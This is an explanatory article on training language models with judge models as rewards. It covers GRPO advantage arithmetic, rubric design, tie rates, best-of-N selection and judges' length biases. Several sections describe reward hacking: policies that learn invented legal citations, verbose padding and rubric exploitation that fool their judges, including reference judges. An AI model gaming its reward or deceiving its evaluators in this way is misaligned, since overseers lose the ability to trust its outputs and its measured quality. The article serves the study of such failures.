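# How judge models used as rewards shape what language models learn

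## What it means to train a model against a judge

Training against a judge is a form of reinforcement learning for language models, meant for tasks that have no answer key. Developers use it for advice, creative writing, medical questions and research reports. One language model, the policy, writes answers, and another, the judge, scores them. The training procedure uses the scores as its reward and changes the policy so that it more often writes answers like the high-scoring ones. The reward contains no other information about quality, so the policy tends to learn whatever the judge scores highly, whether by design or by mistake.

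Suppose a user writes, "My landlord won't return my deposit. What can I do?" The policy produces eight answers, which differ because a language model picks each word partly at random. One sets out the usual steps and asks which country the user lives in. Another offers only two sympathetic sentences. A third cites a tenancy law, with a section number, that does not exist. For each answer, the judge receives the question, the answer and some instructions on what counts as good, and returns a number. Say these three answers get 7, 4 and 8, with the third scoring highest because the judge mistakes the invented citation for precision. The training algorithm, in much recent work GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares each score with the group's average and shifts the policy's parameters slightly to make above-average answers more probable and below-average ones less so. Nothing in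 the process corrects the mistaken 8, so over thousands of prompts, a judge that often accepts invented citations will tend to produce a policy that writes more of them.

Some tasks do not need a judge model. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code against tests. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, says on its page about its Kimi K2 model that mathematics and competition programming can be checked, while a research report usually cannot. The deposit question is like the research report. Many different answers would be good, and their quality depends on accuracy, tone and whether the advice fits the user's country, which a string comparison cannot check.

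### From human comparisons to written criteria

The older substitute for an answer key is a reward model. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer trains a model to predict their choices. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) built their reward models from GPT-3 models by adding an output that returns a single number. Developers usually fit that number with the Bradley–Terry model, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also does. If two answers have rewards *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the one with reward *a* is 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*)). This chance is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 88% when *a* is 2 higher than *b*.

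Nobody can read the criteria directly from a reward model trained on human preferences, because they are implicit in tens of thousands of human choices. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) notes that no one can feasibly summarise the combined effect of so many labels. These models also tend to overfit surface features such as length, formatting quirks and annotator biases, according to *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

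A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model whose prompt describes good answers, so it can work without comparison data. A developer who wants a different standard can rewrite a sentence of the prompt instead of commissioning new labels. But the judge's earlier training decides whatever the prompt leaves open, and that training is about as hard to inspect as a reward model. The boundary between prompted judges and reward models is also less sharp than this description suggests. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned their judges on roughly 164,000 scored examples before using them, and they also use the term "LLM-judge" for reward models.

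The move from human choices to written criteria goes back to December 2022, when Bai and colleagues at Anthropic kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used a language model to label harmlessness. That model received a conversation, two candidate answers and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers recorded the probabilities the model put on each option, collected 182,831 comparisons this way, mixed them with 135,296 human ones and trained a preference model (another name for a reward model) on the combined set. The preference model then supplied the reward. The AI judge in Constitutional AI therefore labelled data before reinforcement learning began and did not score the policy during it.

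The labellers' criteria shaped the assistants' habits, even though their influence was indirect. Anthropic's earlier assistant had often refused controversial questions, which Bai and colleagues attribute to crowdworkers who rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The assistant trained on the written principles was almost never evasive. When trained for too long, however, it became too harsh in some replies and added stock reassurances to others, telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, but the researchers judged this by reading samples and give no measurement.

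In July 2025 Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI turned the criteria into a rubric for each prompt and used a judge's scores directly as the reward. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, usually with access to a good reference answer, and marked each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B (a small open model), wrote 16 answers to every prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored them using the rubric, and GRPO updated the policy. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) relate this to Constitutional AI in Bayesian terms, with the constitution as a prior over criteria that is fixed before any prompt is seen and the rubric as the updated criteria for a given prompt. For the deposit question, "be accurate" might become "says that deadlines for returning deposits depend on the jurisdiction".

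Large developers have adopted the approach. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model of about a trillion parameters that ranks its own answers to creative writing tasks and open questions. Its rubrics cover the assistant's core values, known forms of reward hacking and instructions for particular contexts, and the model can weigh most of them against its "internal priors". *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its developers replaced conventional reward models for hard-to-check tasks with rubric-guided data and used the policy network itself as the judge. They did this while training specialist models, which they then distilled into the final one, so any tastes of the judge would reach users indirectly. *DR Tulu* (2025) is a more specialised model that searches for sources and writes long answers. Its judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each item of a rubric written for the question, and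 the training maximises the expected rubric score.

### Choices in the design of a judge

A judge can score answers one at a time or compare them in pairs. Liu and colleagues mostly had the judge score each answer separately, on a scale from 0 to 9. To separate answers of similar quality, they averaged the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. A judge that puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 gives a reward of 7.4. In their pairwise version, an answer's reward was the share of comparisons it won against the other answers to the same prompt. The judge then doesn't have to keep an absolute scale consistent across thousands of unrelated prompts, but eight answers form 28 pairs, and training took about six times as long on the same hardware. The Kimi K2 developers still chose pairwise comparison.

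The material the judge sees with each answer matters at least as much. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small policy in several setups and tested each trained model on 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. In every row below, the judge gave one overall grade, and only the material shown with the answer changed.

| What the judge received besides the question and the answer | HealthBench score after training |
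|---|---|
| Nothing further | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a language model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that humans wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a language model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The weakest arrangement is a judge that sees the question and the answer being graded but has neither a rubric nor a reference answer (a correct answer for comparison). Adding either one helped a good deal. Combining them worked best, with the reference answer used only to write the rubric. In the study's main comparison, using the same generic criteria for every prompt did worse than using prompt-specific rubrics, because the generic criteria missed what each question required.

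Training with rubrics seems to work better than training with the bare grade, but the HealthBench margin probably overstates how much the models improved. HealthBench also marks answers against rubrics, so a policy trained on rubrics has been trained for a similar kind of test. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini was also both the training judge and the evaluator. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where the judge's preferences have little effect on scores, the best rubric method still beat the bare grade, but by a relative 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

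A judge can also apply a rubric in more than one way. It can check each criterion separately and let a formula with fixed weights combine the results, or it can read the whole list and give one grade, as in the table. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results from the single grade and found the fixed weights brittle, but a single grade doesn't show which criteria earned the points.

The judge's input limits which errors it can catch. *DR Tulu* applies its rubric to the final response, after the model has finished thinking and searching. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* describes a separate judge that checks an answer sentence by sentence for claims that the supplied material doesn't support. In the deposit example, a judge that isn't given the relevant statute and doesn't already know the law can only assess whether the citation looks plausible, and a policy can learn to make citations look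 plausible.

Developers must also choose which model judges. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 use the policy itself, so the judge can improve along with the policy, but a model that cannot recognise a mistake in its own writing will probably also miss it when judging. As a precaution, Moonshot AI keeps updating the judging side of Kimi K2 on tasks with checkable answers. This helps with essays only if skill at recognising correct mathematics carries over to judging them, which seems partly plausible but is a lot to assume.

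### Reward hacking

The invented tenancy law is a small case of reward hacking: the judge's score goes up without a rise in the quality it is meant to measure. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias here means whatever the judge systematically rewards beyond quality, such as length, flattery or an answer's praise of itself. They define hacking as growth in the average bias term during training while average true quality stays level or falls. This definition is fairly strict, since it excludes a policy that becomes slightly more accurate and much more flattering, even though part of that policy's higher score comes from flattery. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses a related and stricter term, overoptimization,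 for the range in which true reward drops as measured reward climbs.

Simple noise cannot produce such a drop. Gao and colleagues consider the case where the score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting high scores then favours upward noise as well as quality, and the expected gain in quality is the gain in score multiplied by Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, half of any improvement in score is real, so true quality rises more slowly than the score but does not fall. If true quality does fall, either the noise breaks these assumptions or training has pushed the model towards outputs that the judge overrates.

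Their experiment, from October 2022, showed that it does fall. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so Gao and colleagues let a reward model of 6 billion parameters stand in for the truth and called its score the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, trained policies against the smaller models, and followed both scores. The score used in training kept climbing. The gold reward climbed at first and then declined, along a curve that they fitted as

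*R*(*d*) = *d* (α − β log *d*)

where *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the distance at which the policy is back to the quality it started with. On this curve, then, most of the way to losing everything gained lies beyond the best stopping point, and the training score gives no sign of having passed it. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak without removing the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely did better than chance.

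Those were learned reward models built on GPT-3, which is several generations old. Studies from 2026 reproduce the rise and fall with language-model judges, though so far only on policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues found that most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from non-reasoning judges while their ratings from a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, fell. Wang and colleagues added a bonus for a known bias to an ordinary judge's score, so they could also track the score without the bonus. In six of their eight set-ups, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell.

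A reference judge is a stronger judge, or in some studies a panel of them, that checks the trained policy but never supplies its reward. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b in this role, and also used its labels to train the smaller judges. Researchers need a stand-in of this kind because they can't directly measure true quality on open-ended tasks. But a reference judge is also a language model, so its biases may overlap with those of the training judge, and some policies in the same study learned to deceive it as well. A reference score that falls while the training score rises is therefore good evidence of reward hacking, but a high reference score is much weaker evidence that the answers are good.

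## How a judge's score changes the model

GRPO turns the judge's scores into changes in the probabilities of particular words. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for mathematics problems as a version of an older method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), that uses less computation. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect, and counts an answer as good if its reward is higher than predicted. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of a second network's prediction.

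A step begins with the policy writing a group of answers to one prompt. Shao and colleagues used 64 answers, while later studies with judges often use 8 or 16. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often needs far more answers per prompt than older methods, because an answer's value depends entirely on its peers. The judge scores every answer. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the answer's advantage:

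*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Here *r* is the answer's reward. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

If the eight answers to the deposit question score 7, 4, 8, 6, 5, 6, 7 and 5, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.31. The sound answer with a score of 7 has an advantage of 0.76, the answer consisting of two sympathetic sentences has −1.53, and the answer with the invented tenancy law has +1.53, twice that of the sound answer. Every word in an answer gets the same advantage, so the update favours the invented section number along with any sensible advice around it. Over many prompts, the sensible advice will also appear in low-scoring answers, and the patterns that gain most are those that regularly occur with high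 scores.

Clipping limits how much a single batch can change the model. Once a word's probability has moved by more than a set proportion in the favoured direction, commonly 20%, moving it further does not improve the objective. This matters when developers update the model several times on the same batch, as Liu and colleagues did. Shao and colleagues updated it only once per batch, so clipping had no effect.

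The KL penalty applies throughout the run. It grows as the policy's word probabilities move away from those of a reference copy, usually the model before training. Shao and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.04. Liu and colleagues set the weight to zero because the penalty brought no improvement. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model for English and Indian languages, also lists a weight of zero for its main runs. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective pulls the policy back towards its starting point.

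### Eight answers and a yes-or-no judge

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with a judge that only accepts or rejects, so that every reward is 1 or 0. If the judge accepts one answer out of eight, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.354, and the accepted answer has an advantage of 0.875 / 0.354, or about 2.47. If it accepts four, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.535, and each accepted answer has an advantage of about 0.94. (Some implementations compute the standard deviation slightly differently and get 2.65 and 1.)

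| Accepted answers out of eight | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer | Strength of the whole update, compared with an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none accepted | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 | 66% |
| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 | 87% |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 | 100% |
| 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 | 66% |
| 8 | 0 | none rejected | 0% |

The last column uses a result that Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. With yes-or-no rewards, the update points from the rejected answers towards the accepted ones, with a strength of √(*k*(*G* − *k*)) / *G*, where *k* is the number of accepted answers and *G* is the size of the group. An accepted answer therefore gets the largest push when it is the only one accepted, but an even split moves the policy more overall.

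If the judge accepts all eight answers in a group, or none, their scores are equal and the group does not change the model. When each answer has a probability *p* of acceptance, this happens with probability *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸, which is under 1% when *p* is 0.5 and about 66% when *p* is 0.05. On Big-Math, a set of about 216,000 mathematics problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of groups with equal scores at 44% for groups of eight. A variant of GRPO called DAPO discards these groups and samples others.

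Because the mean drops out, only score differences within a group affect what the policy learns. Adding one point to every answer's score leaves training unchanged, unless it pushes several answers to the top of the scale, where they tie. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves the extreme case for a reward that combines a judge's score of some reasoning with the chance that the reasoning leads to a successful result. If the judge gives every attempt at a problem the same score, the ranking depends only on the chance of success. Uniform generosity is therefore fairly harmless with graded scores. Strictness matters more with yes-or-no verdicts, because it determines how many answers pass and so how strongly each one counts.

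The table also shows how the effect of a judge's mistake depends on the prompt. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts one bad answer out of eight. On a hard prompt, where the other seven are also bad and the judge rejects them, the accepted answer gets an advantage of 2.47. A correct judge would have given all eight an advantage of zero. On an easier prompt, where the judge also accepts three good answers, the bad answer gets only 0.94, as does each of the good ones. If the judge accepts six good answers, the advantage falls to 0.35. False positives therefore have the largest effect where good answers are rare, which is also one of the conditions for systematic exploitation. False negatives have the largest effect on easy prompts, where a good answer gets −2.47 if it is the only one the judge rejects.

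*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on errors in automatic checking, concludes that GRPO raises the rate at which answers are accepted, false positives included. This rests on an idealised analysis showing that GRPO raises the policy's success rate above that of the reference copy, a result that holds for any yes-or-no reward. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, which reduces the extra weight on a lone accepted answer but doesn't remove it. Such an answer then counts 1.75 times as much as one in an even split, instead of about 2.6 times.

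### Turning verdicts into rewards

Judges for open-ended tasks usually give more than one yes-or-no verdict per answer. When the judge checks each criterion of a rubric separately, the reward can be the summed weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of all positive weights. Two answers that meet the same criteria then get the same reward, however much they differ otherwise.

Whole-number scores from 0 to 9 also produce ties, since a group of eight answers may easily contain three 7s. The probability-weighted average that Liu and colleagues used breaks many of these ties. Two answers whose most likely score is 7 might get 7.4 and 6.9, depending on the probabilities the judge gives the other scores, and GRPO then treats them differently.

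Finer scores help only if small differences between them mean something, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Eight scores between 7.00 and 7.02 give advantages as large as eight scores spread in the same pattern from 0 to 9. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes each reward as quality plus noise and shows that the division amplifies the noise when the answers are close in quality. In an experiment on open-ended tasks with a Bradley–Terry reward, leaving out the division improved the quality and variety of the answers. Raj and colleagues kept the division in an experimental run but never let the divisor fall below about 0.05.

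With pairwise judging, an answer's reward is the fraction of its comparisons within the group that it wins. If the judge's choices are consistent, the rewards of eight answers are 7/7, 6/7 and so on down to 0, and the advantages run from +1.43 to −1.43 however good or bad the answers are. Such a group always produces a full-sized update, even when the eight answers are equally good and the ranking is arbitrary. The average reward stays at one half throughout training, so it can't be used to track progress. Liu and colleagues instead compared the policy's answers with those of a fixed model, GPT-4o.

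Comparing every pair of *G* answers takes *G*(*G* − 1)/2 calls to the judge, or 120 for sixteen answers. Raj and colleagues cut this to 16 by placing the answers in a ring and comparing each one only with its two neighbours. Every answer appears once in first position and once in second, which cancels a judge's tendency to favour one position. But each answer's result then depends on its neighbours, so a mediocre answer between two poor ones will look better than it is.

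The judge had to rank one answer above the other, so no group it scored ended with equal rewards. The training data mixed judged prompts with mathematics and multiple-choice questions that a program checked, in a ratio of 70 to 30. All the judged groups were kept, but between 35% and 49% of the program-checked groups were dropped because all their answers received the same reward. As a result, the policy trained on a ratio of roughly 80 to 20.

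*Reasoning Arena* (2026) addresses the neighbour problem. It also keeps the number of comparisons proportional to the number of answers, but it fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results instead of counting wins, so a win against a strong opponent counts for more. In *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which deals with long open-ended answers, scoring each answer separately led to an average result of 38.98, and comparing every pair led to 46.25. A tournament scored 6.03 points higher than comparing every pair, with 21 judge calls per prompt instead of 28. It isn't clear why the tournament did better with fewer calls. The advantage of comparison over separate scoring is easier to believe, because a judge that sees one answer at a time can't adjust its score to the rest of the group.

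### Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

If GRPO uses only the differences within a group, a judge's overall accuracy may be a poor guide to its value in training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the protocol judges followed when giving verdicts. The researchers trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The judge, either Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger gpt-oss-20b, scored eight answers per question. A reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, then graded the trained policies on two test sets per field, which gave 16 comparisons for each change of protocol. The researchers measured the training judges' accuracy by comparing their verdicts on stored answers with the combined verdicts of three stronger models.

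They also measured ties in two ways. The tie rate is the share of answer pairs in a group that have identical rewards, and the uniformity rate is the share of groups in which all rewards are identical. If six answers get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs tie, a rate of 53.6%, but the group isn't uniform. The advantages are +0.44 for each of the six, −0.27 for the answer that got 0.6 and −2.40 for the one that got 0. The policy can learn from this group to avoid the worst answer, but it can't learn which of the six top-scoring answers is best.

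In one variation, the judge rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and field, and produced the better policy in 10 of the 16 tests. These results fit poorly with the idea that the judge's accuracy drives training. With gpt-oss-20b as judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings but produced the better policy in seven of eight tests. With Qwen2.5-3B as judge, ratings were more accurate in three of four settings but produced the better policy in only three of eight tests.

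This is suggestive, but 13 of the 16 differences are below 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The accuracy figures also aren't strictly comparable. A rating of 7 where the stronger models average 9 counts as 80% agreement, while two verdicts of "true" on the same criterion count as full agreement. This way of counting may explain part of the apparent loss of accuracy.

The order of the judge's output mattered too. Zhang and colleagues compared writing a critique before the verdict, writing one after it, and writing none. Writing the critique after the verdict gave the best policy, or tied for best, in 12 of the 16 tests. With Qwen2.5-3B, it beat critique-first in all eight tests, even though tie rates rose in all four settings, so finer rewards can't explain the gain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge writes a mistaken critique and then follows it. If that were the only cause, omitting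 the critique should help just as much, because a critique written after the verdict can't change it. Omitting it helped less, so some of the difference probably comes from the wording of the prompt or from chance.

One case suggests that even frequent ties can be fairly harmless. When gpt-oss-20b judged Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers without writing a critique, 69.4% of pairs tied and 38.8% of groups were uniform. When it wrote a critique first, the rates were 34.8% and 6.2%. Yet the trained policies scored almost the same on HealthBench, at 0.262 and 0.261. The tie rates come from a single run, so this is only weak evidence against using the tie rate to measure a judge's usefulness.

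For the last change, the judge assessed all criteria in one call instead of one call per criterion. This saves computation, but accuracy fell in seven of eight settings, uniform groups became more common in all eight, and the policy did worse in 10 of 16 tests. As a judge, Qwen2.5-3B also became more lenient, especially on criteria in the first and middle parts of the list. When it judged Qwen3-1.7B on scientific questions, uniform groups rose from 2.6% to 33.8%, and the two test scores fell by 0.011 and 0.022.

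Zhang and colleagues repeated the three comparisons with Qwen2.5-7B as both policy and judge. Ratings beat true-or-false verdicts in three of four tests, and giving the verdict before the critique beat giving the critique first in three of four. Single-call judging won two tests and lost two.

There is a theoretical reason to expect only a loose connection between a reward model's accuracy and how quickly a policy improves. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model gives a policy's answers nearly equal rewards, both the measured and the true reward rise slowly. An accurate reward model can still give nearly equal rewards, so a more accurate model can train a policy more slowly. The best reward model can also depend on the policy, because the same model may separate one policy's answers well and another's badly. GRPO's division by the standard deviation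 should offset some of the slowness but also add noise.

Liu and colleagues found a much larger gap between a judge's accuracy and the results of training with it. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the reference judge, their 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9. Yet policies trained with the larger judge ended with falling reference scores, while the reference score of a policy trained with the smaller judge rose sharply. Much of that rise came from deceiving the reference judge, so the smaller judge wasn't necessarily better for training. But agreement on a fixed test set failed to predict the results of training. The test answers came from other models, and a policy in training can move towards kinds of answers that the test set doesn't contain.

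#### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-N selection provides a second test and requires no training. A model writes several answers to one prompt, and the judge selects the one it scores highest. As in GRPO, only the order of answers within the prompt matters. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The judge's choices achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have brought.

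Most of the pooled correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts had weaker answers overall, and the judge and the labels agreed on that. These differences accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the labels, but GRPO removes them when it subtracts the group's mean. Ties were a further problem, because GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values, and about 67% of pairs tied.

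Landesberg then tested five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Share of the possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

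The pooled correlation ranks the five judges correctly, while the correlation within prompts swaps two of them. A developer who only wanted to pick the best judge from this list could have used the pooled correlation. But a correlation of 0.47 makes a judge sound more useful than it is, since that judge achieves less than a quarter of the possible improvement.

Asking GPT-5 to compare answers directly recovered much of the lost information. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. When the separate scores were tied but one answer was labeled better, direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time, so the judge could often tell the answers apart even though its separate scores didn't show it. The sample included 500 very easy pairs, which inflate the result. In a stricter test with four answers and a fixed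 budget, full pairwise comparison did worse than separate scores.

Landesberg did not train a model, and the answers in the main test came from several models or system prompts. GRPO compares answers from one policy, which are probably harder to tell apart. A pilot with several answers from one model suggests this too, although it covered only 24 prompts. The pooled correlation was 0.70, but the judge achieved only 2.2% of the possible improvement.

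Zhang and colleagues got much better results from best-of-N selection. The answers their judges chose scored higher than a single answer in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points with 4 candidates and 17.2 with 40. Their judges and the reference judge used the same rubric for each question, which makes the task easier and the agreement less surprising.

A judge's accuracy still matters for how far a policy can fool it. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) compares 12 combinations of small policies and judges, where the judges were not shown the correct answer. It measures each judge by its AUC, the chance that it scores a right answer above a wrong one. Judges with a higher AUC were less deeply fooled by the end of training, with a rank correlation of −0.69 and a wide interval of −0.94 to −0.14. AUC measures how well a judge orders answers, so it is closer to what GRPO uses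 than the share of correct verdicts is.

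## How judges come to reward detail and length

GRPO reinforces the traits that distinguish high-scoring answers in a group from low-scoring ones, and length is one of the easiest traits for a policy to change. Whether longer answers score higher depends on what the judge model already prefers and on the criteria it receives.

### What judges favour without a rubric

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured what 21 language models favour when they choose the better of two answers. The models came from seven families, including Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma, but none was a GPT, Claude or Gemini model. Each model chose the better answer in 50,013 pairs from 17 public datasets. In separate calls, it picked the answer with more of each of 87 attributes, such as detail level, elaboration, verbosity, assertiveness, directness and hedging, regardless of which answer was better.

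The researchers asked the judges every attribute question twice, once with the answers in each order, and counted a comparison only if the judge picked the same answer both times. On those comparisons, two judges that disagreed about the winner still agreed about an attribute 85.9% of the time. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two answers about home workouts. All 19 found one answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict found the other more insightful. The judges apparently disagreed about how much each quality should count. This agreement about attributes is limited to fairly clear cases, though, and fell to 69.5% when the researchers used one reading per comparison instead of two.

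To estimate how much each attribute counts, Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each judge's own choices:

P(the judge prefers answer A) = σ(*b* + *w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*₈₇*d*₈₇)

Each *d* is +1 if A has more of an attribute, −1 if B has more, and 0 if the judge gave no consistent verdict. Each *w* is an attribute's weight, *b* is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. If *b* is zero and the answers differ on only one attribute, a weight of 0.4 means the judge picks the answer with more of it about 60% of the time.

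The second column below gives the size of each weight, ignoring its sign, on a scale where the average attribute has a weight of 1. The last column gives the share of the labels that came with the datasets that match the rule of always picking the answer with more of the attribute.

| Attribute | Size of weight | Agreement between judges that chose different winners | Dataset labels matched |
|---|---|---|---|
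| Final-answer correctness | 3.94 | 66.0% | 78.8% |
| Completeness | 1.29 | 81.9% | 71.3% |
| Conciseness | 1.29 | 76.6% | 54.7% |
| Directness | 0.81 | 79.5% | 59.6% |
| Verbosity | 0.80 | 92.5% | 58.7% |
| Detail level | 0.65 | 92.5% | 63.5% |
| Assertiveness | 0.64 | 85.0% | 64.9% |
| Hedging | 0.57 | 89.4% | 54.3% |
| Elaboration | 0.49 | 82.3% | 64.7% |

Correct final answers affect these judges' decisions far more than detail or length, and conciseness has about twice the weight of detail level. But the judges could still prefer long answers. More detailed answers are usually also more complete and informative, so the regression may credit completeness with much of the effect of detail. The second column also ignores signs, so it doesn't show whether verbosity helped or hurt an answer.

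The last column can't answer the question either, because its labels come from people, other models and benchmark rules, not from the 21 judges. It does show that no single preference about length is right for every dataset. Always picking the more verbose answer matches 79% of the labels in Nectar, which was labelled by AI, but only 27% in PPE Best-of-K, which was labelled by benchmark rules.

The judges' weights also differ considerably. When Cao and colleagues used the same attribute comparisons in every judge's regression, Gemma-3-27B still weighted empathy more heavily than correctness, while Mistral-Small-24B's largest positive weight was on formatting. Replacing one judge with another could therefore change a policy's behavior even if the prompt stays the same.

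### How a rubric rewards additions

A rubric gives a policy a more direct reason to write at length. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn a judge's yes-or-no verdicts into a reward with this formula:

reward = (weights of desired items present + weights of pitfalls avoided) / (sum of all weights, ignoring signs)

Suppose the rubric for the deposit question gives a weight of 5 to saying that deadlines depend on the jurisdiction, 3 to suggesting a written demand, 2 to mentioning a small-claims court, and 2 to avoiding the pitfall of advising the tenant to threaten the landlord. The weights add up to 12, so a short answer that leaves out only the court scores 10/12, or 0.83. A longer answer that adds the court scores 1, even if it gives the wrong court fee, because no criterion covers fees.

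GRPO removes the scale of the scores, so the small gap doesn't weaken the update. If only one of eight answers mentions the court and the other seven are the short version, the one that mentions it gets an advantage of +2.47, the same as if a yes-or-no judge had accepted only that answer. A minor criterion can therefore produce a full-sized update once all the answers meet the major ones.

Suppose an extra sentence has a probability *p* of meeting an unmet criterion of weight *w*, and a probability *q* of breaking a met criterion of weight *v*. The incentive to add the sentence is its expected effect on the reward, which is (*pw* − *qv*) divided by the sum of the weights. Because the reward has no penalty for taking up the reader's time, a sentence that can't break any criterion on the list (*q* = 0) can only help, even if it is dull or false.

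How often this happens depends on the mix of criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain. Specific statements of fact made up 49.4%, lists of items 17.9%, style and formatting 11.3%, and safety disclaimers 8.4%. Only 8.6% of the weight went to avoiding something, such as false statements or invented eligibility rules. This imbalance is understandable, since it is much easier for a rubric writer to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could mislead or bore its reader.

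### Training with a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific prompts to find out what such rubrics teach. They used GRPO with 16 answers per prompt and did four main runs, one for each combination of field and judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was gpt-oss-120b, which costs substantially more to run. Three reference judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the same answers against the same rubrics.

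A rising reward can mean better answers or more mistakes by the judge. To separate the two, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but had not credited 25 steps earlier. They defined

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the newly credited criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the panel unanimously rejects the one with weight 3, the rate is 30%. This estimate is cautious, because a credit that only two of the three judges reject doesn't count as exploitation.

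| Training judge and field | Verdicts that wrongly gave credit, before training | Exploitation rate during training | Growth in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% | 4.1 times |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% | 2.4 times |
| gpt-oss-120b, medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 2.8 times |
| gpt-oss-120b, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend | 1.6 times |

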